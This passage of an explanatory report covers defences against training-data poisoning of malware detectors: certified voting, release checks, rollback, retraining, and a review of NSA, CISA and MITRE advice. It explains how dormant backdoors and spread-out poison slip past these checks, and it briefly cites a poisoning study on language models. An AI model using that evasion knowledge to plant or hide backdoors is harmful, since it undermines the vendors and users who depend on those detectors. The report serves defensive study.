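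If the model trained without the item classifies 950 of 1,000 test files correctly and the model trained with it classifies 930 correctly, the item fails the check. A message full of dictionary words could lower accuracy this way because it changes the scores of many ordinary messages. A backdoor file passes because the test set contains no malware with the trigger, so both models classify about 950 files correctly. A single poisoned file may also have too little effect to change the model's classifications, even though 100 of them together would.

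RONI could also reject useful training files. Training on a new kind of harmless program may slightly worsen the detector's results on older test files while improving its results on next month's. The defender also has to train at least one extra model for every incoming file, which means at least 10,000 models a day in the example above. Repeating each test to reduce the effect of chance multiplies that number.

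### Votes that a few files cannot change

Most defences work against the attacks their designers tried, but a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given size can change a particular verdict. One such defence, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their verdicts by vote.

A hash function, which turns each file into a number, decides which part the file belongs to. The number depends only on the file itself, so adding one file can't move any other file to a different part. It changes the training data of one model and can therefore change at most one vote. If that vote switches sides, the winning verdict loses a vote and the other gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. The number of added or deleted files that a verdict is certain to survive is

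ρ = (votes for the verdict − votes against it − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the other verdict and 0 if it would not. With k models, ρ can't exceed k/2.

With 100 poisoned files for one target, the Bi-Iocane training set would hold about 168,850 files. A "malicious" verdict needs a lead of more than 200 votes to survive 100 insertions when ties count as benign. The vendor can get that lead from fewer models that almost all agree or from more models that agree less often.

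| Number of parts | Files per model | "Malicious" votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 840 | 201 (100%) |
| 500 | 338 | 351 (70%) |
| 1,000 | 169 | 601 (60%) |
| 3,000 | 56 | 1,601 (53%) |

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. With 1,000 parts, each model has about 169 files from which to learn what malware looks like. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on images. For at least half of the test images, the verdict was certain to stay the same after up to the number of insertions or deletions shown in the last column.

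| Images | Parts | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

For digits, even weak models are accurate when their votes are combined. For photographs, splitting the training data into more parts worsened both the accuracy and the guarantee, because the models became too weak to give the winning answer a large lead in votes. Levine and Feizi also tested traffic signs, but not malware, and the malware studies described so far don't use their method, so it is unclear whether malware detection would behave more like the digits or the photographs.

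A larger training set helps the vendor only if the attacker can supply a limited number of files. If the attacker supplies a share p of all N files, the vendor must split the training set into more than 2pN parts to survive the attack, so each model trains on fewer than 1/(2p) files. At 1% poison, that is fewer than 50 files, however large the training set. But if the attacker can supply only 100 files in total, a vendor with ten million files can train 1,000 models on 10,000 files each and keep the same guarantee.

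This suggests combining the vote with provenance records. If the vendor assigns files to parts by sender, all files from one account influence the same model, and ten accounts can change at most ten votes no matter how many files they send. With 100 parts, a "malicious" verdict would then need only 61 votes, and each model could learn from about 1,700 files. The same reasoning supports this guarantee, but it hasn't been tested here and fails if the attacker controls more accounts than the vendor allowed for.

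Levine and Feizi offer a much stronger guarantee against attackers who change only labels. In that case, every model can learn general patterns from all the files and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photographs was 89.0%, and at least half the verdicts were guaranteed to stay the same if 392 labels were changed. The proof assumes the files are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover label spoofing, where the attacker also supplies the file.

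The guarantees may also be too cautious. They assume that one poisoned item is enough to spoil the model trained on its part of the data, which *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes is often untrue. A verdict without a certificate may therefore survive a real attack. There may be little room for a much better proof, though. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting over separate parts comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if an unproven conjecture holds and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

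Voting also takes more computing time when the detector is in use, since 1,000 models have to classify every file. Methods that limit the influence of unusual data, such as the robust statistics in Antidote, need less computation but don't provide this kind of guarantee for individual verdicts. DP-SGD reduced accuracy too much in Tian and colleagues' Windows test.

### Checks at release

Bursztein recommends running a new model alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on its verdicts, before putting it into service. Alternatives are to test it on past data or release it for a small share of the traffic. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately before launch. His advice comes from work on Google's defences against abuse, but he does not report how many attacks these checks stopped.

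The checks should catch crude damage, such as the lost recall and higher threshold in the ingestion experiment. A dormant backdoor has no effect the vendor can measure, so it passes both the comparison and the test on the golden dataset.

Gradual poisoning can go unnoticed if the vendor compares each new model only with the previous one. Also comparing it with a model from several months earlier would show the cumulative change, but that change would include legitimate drift.

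A golden dataset has to come from outside the incoming feed, or the attacker may be able to influence its labels. At 80 files a day, analysts would need 25 working days to check 2,000 files by hand. They would also have to keep replacing old samples, because a detector that does well on last year's malware can still miss newer samples.

Releasing a model to a few customers first limits the harm from errors that people notice. If Microsoft had first sent its faulty 2013 signatures to only 1% of machines, the false alarms would have reached thousands of customers instead of hundreds of thousands, provided that someone reported the problem before the wider release. Missed malware prompts no such reports, so an attacker who waits several weeks before using a trigger will find the new model on every machine.

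The attacker's preparation also depends on what the vendor reveals. Bursztein advises returning as little information as possible, delaying it, and not disclosing confidence scores. These measures would seriously hinder RAMP, which needs many numerical scores for each poisoned file, but they would not stop attackers who design triggers on their own models.

### Rolling back and retraining

If a vendor deploys a poisoned model, it can return to an earlier version. To do so, it needs a stored copy of that version and its threshold, and some idea of when the poisoned data arrived. Bursztein also recommends preparing an incident plan that includes a way to delay or halt processing while engineers investigate. Kloft and Laskov's second detector rolls back automatically when it raises too many false alarms.

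An older version of a detector misses more new malware. Saul and colleagues' classifier without updates was on average about five and a half months older than the monthly updated one, and it missed 22 more of every 1,000 malicious files. If the loss grows steadily, each extra month of age adds about four misses per 1,000.

In the earlier example of a dormant backdoor, the last clean model would be about 20 weeks old when the attacker used the trigger, and it would miss roughly 18 more malicious files per 1,000. A vendor that sees 100,000 malicious files a month would miss 1,800 more each month, far more than the 50 triggered files in an earlier example. If analysts already know the trigger, blocking programs that contain it may do less harm than a full rollback, but this would also block ordinary software if the trigger is made of common values.

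The lasting repair is to retrain without the suspect data. Schoepf found that removing only the files investigators are sure about can leave much of the damage in place. Removing too much often does less harm than removing too little. In the example, all the poisoned files arrived in one week of a 26-week window, so dropping the whole week would remove 3.8% of the training data. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the files over many weeks and accounts.

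The vendor also has to start from weights that the poison did not shape, and to check any labels that the poisoned model assigned.

### Slower updates and missed threats

Quarantine, manual review and staged release all delay learning. By the same rough estimate, holding every new file for a month would make the Windows detector miss about four more malicious files per 1,000, or 400 more a month for the vendor with 100,000 malicious files. These extra misses would occur every month, even if no poisoning attack ever came.

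Android detectors can lose accuracy much faster than Windows detectors. Chen and colleagues' Android classifier lost nearly four points of F1 a month, so a month's delay that a Windows vendor might accept could reduce accuracy too much on Android. Average losses also understate the harm of a delay just after a new malware family appears, when a quick update can prevent the most infections.

The number of missed files is a poor measure of harm, because one piece of ransomware aimed at a hospital can do more damage than hundreds of nuisance programs. Vendors can avoid some of the delay by training immediately on files that analysts have checked or that come from established partners, and holding only anonymous uploads. They could also use signatures to block urgent new malware while the uploads are held, but writing those signatures automatically from unchecked uploads would repeat Microsoft's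 2013 mistake.

### How much of the official advice has been tested?

The guidance from NSA, CISA and their partners covers AI systems in general. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the guidance to defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of these organisations can choose their data suppliers, which helps explain why the guidance emphasises trusted sources and digital signatures.

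MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Sanitize Training Data*, also advises developers to remove poisoned data before training, to repeat this for models that use active learning, and to filter what enters the training set. PromptRiskDB also lists MITRE's advice to keep a full history of each dataset, including its source and every change. A copy of the catalogue at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, recommends giving only approved users access to training data, but uploading a file to a scanning service doesn't require that access.

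The table compares this advice with the experiments on security data described so far.

| Advice | Source | Evidence on security data |
|---|---|---|
| Keep provenance records | NSA, MITRE | UTrace identified 98.4% of malicious suppliers in a test with ten suppliers. Records don't block poison. |
| Sanitise data before every training run | NSA, MITRE | Filters found anywhere from none to all of the poison, depending on the trigger and the features searched. |
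| Let several models decide | NSA | The filter by Dolejš and colleagues stopped 95.6% of heavily altered files and lost 15.5% of clean data. |
| Add more clean data | NSA | A lower poisoning rate weakened one backdoor in a tree model but could strengthen another in a neural network. |
| Remove near-duplicates | NSA | Not tested against Bi-Iocane, which relies on many similar files. |
| Restrict access to training data | MITRE | No test, and not relevant to public uploads. |
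| Cap each user's share, compare models, use a golden dataset | Bursztein | Practical experience at Google, without published measurements. |

The NSA recommends combining distinct models because poison may affect only some of them. This holds when the models learn from separate data, as in Levine and Feizi's method, but models trained on the same poisoned files can all learn the same backdoor.

Outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones also has limits. NSA partly acknowledges this by recommending the method only for small numbers of poisoned examples. If malware detectors behave like the language models in the 250-document study, a larger archive will not dilute the attack.

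NSA gives no detection rates or costs for its recommendations. It calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and says nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it. It asks companies that supply datasets and large models to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. Customers could ask a security vendor for the same evidence, and also ask how much clean data its filters discard and how long it keeps its submission logs.
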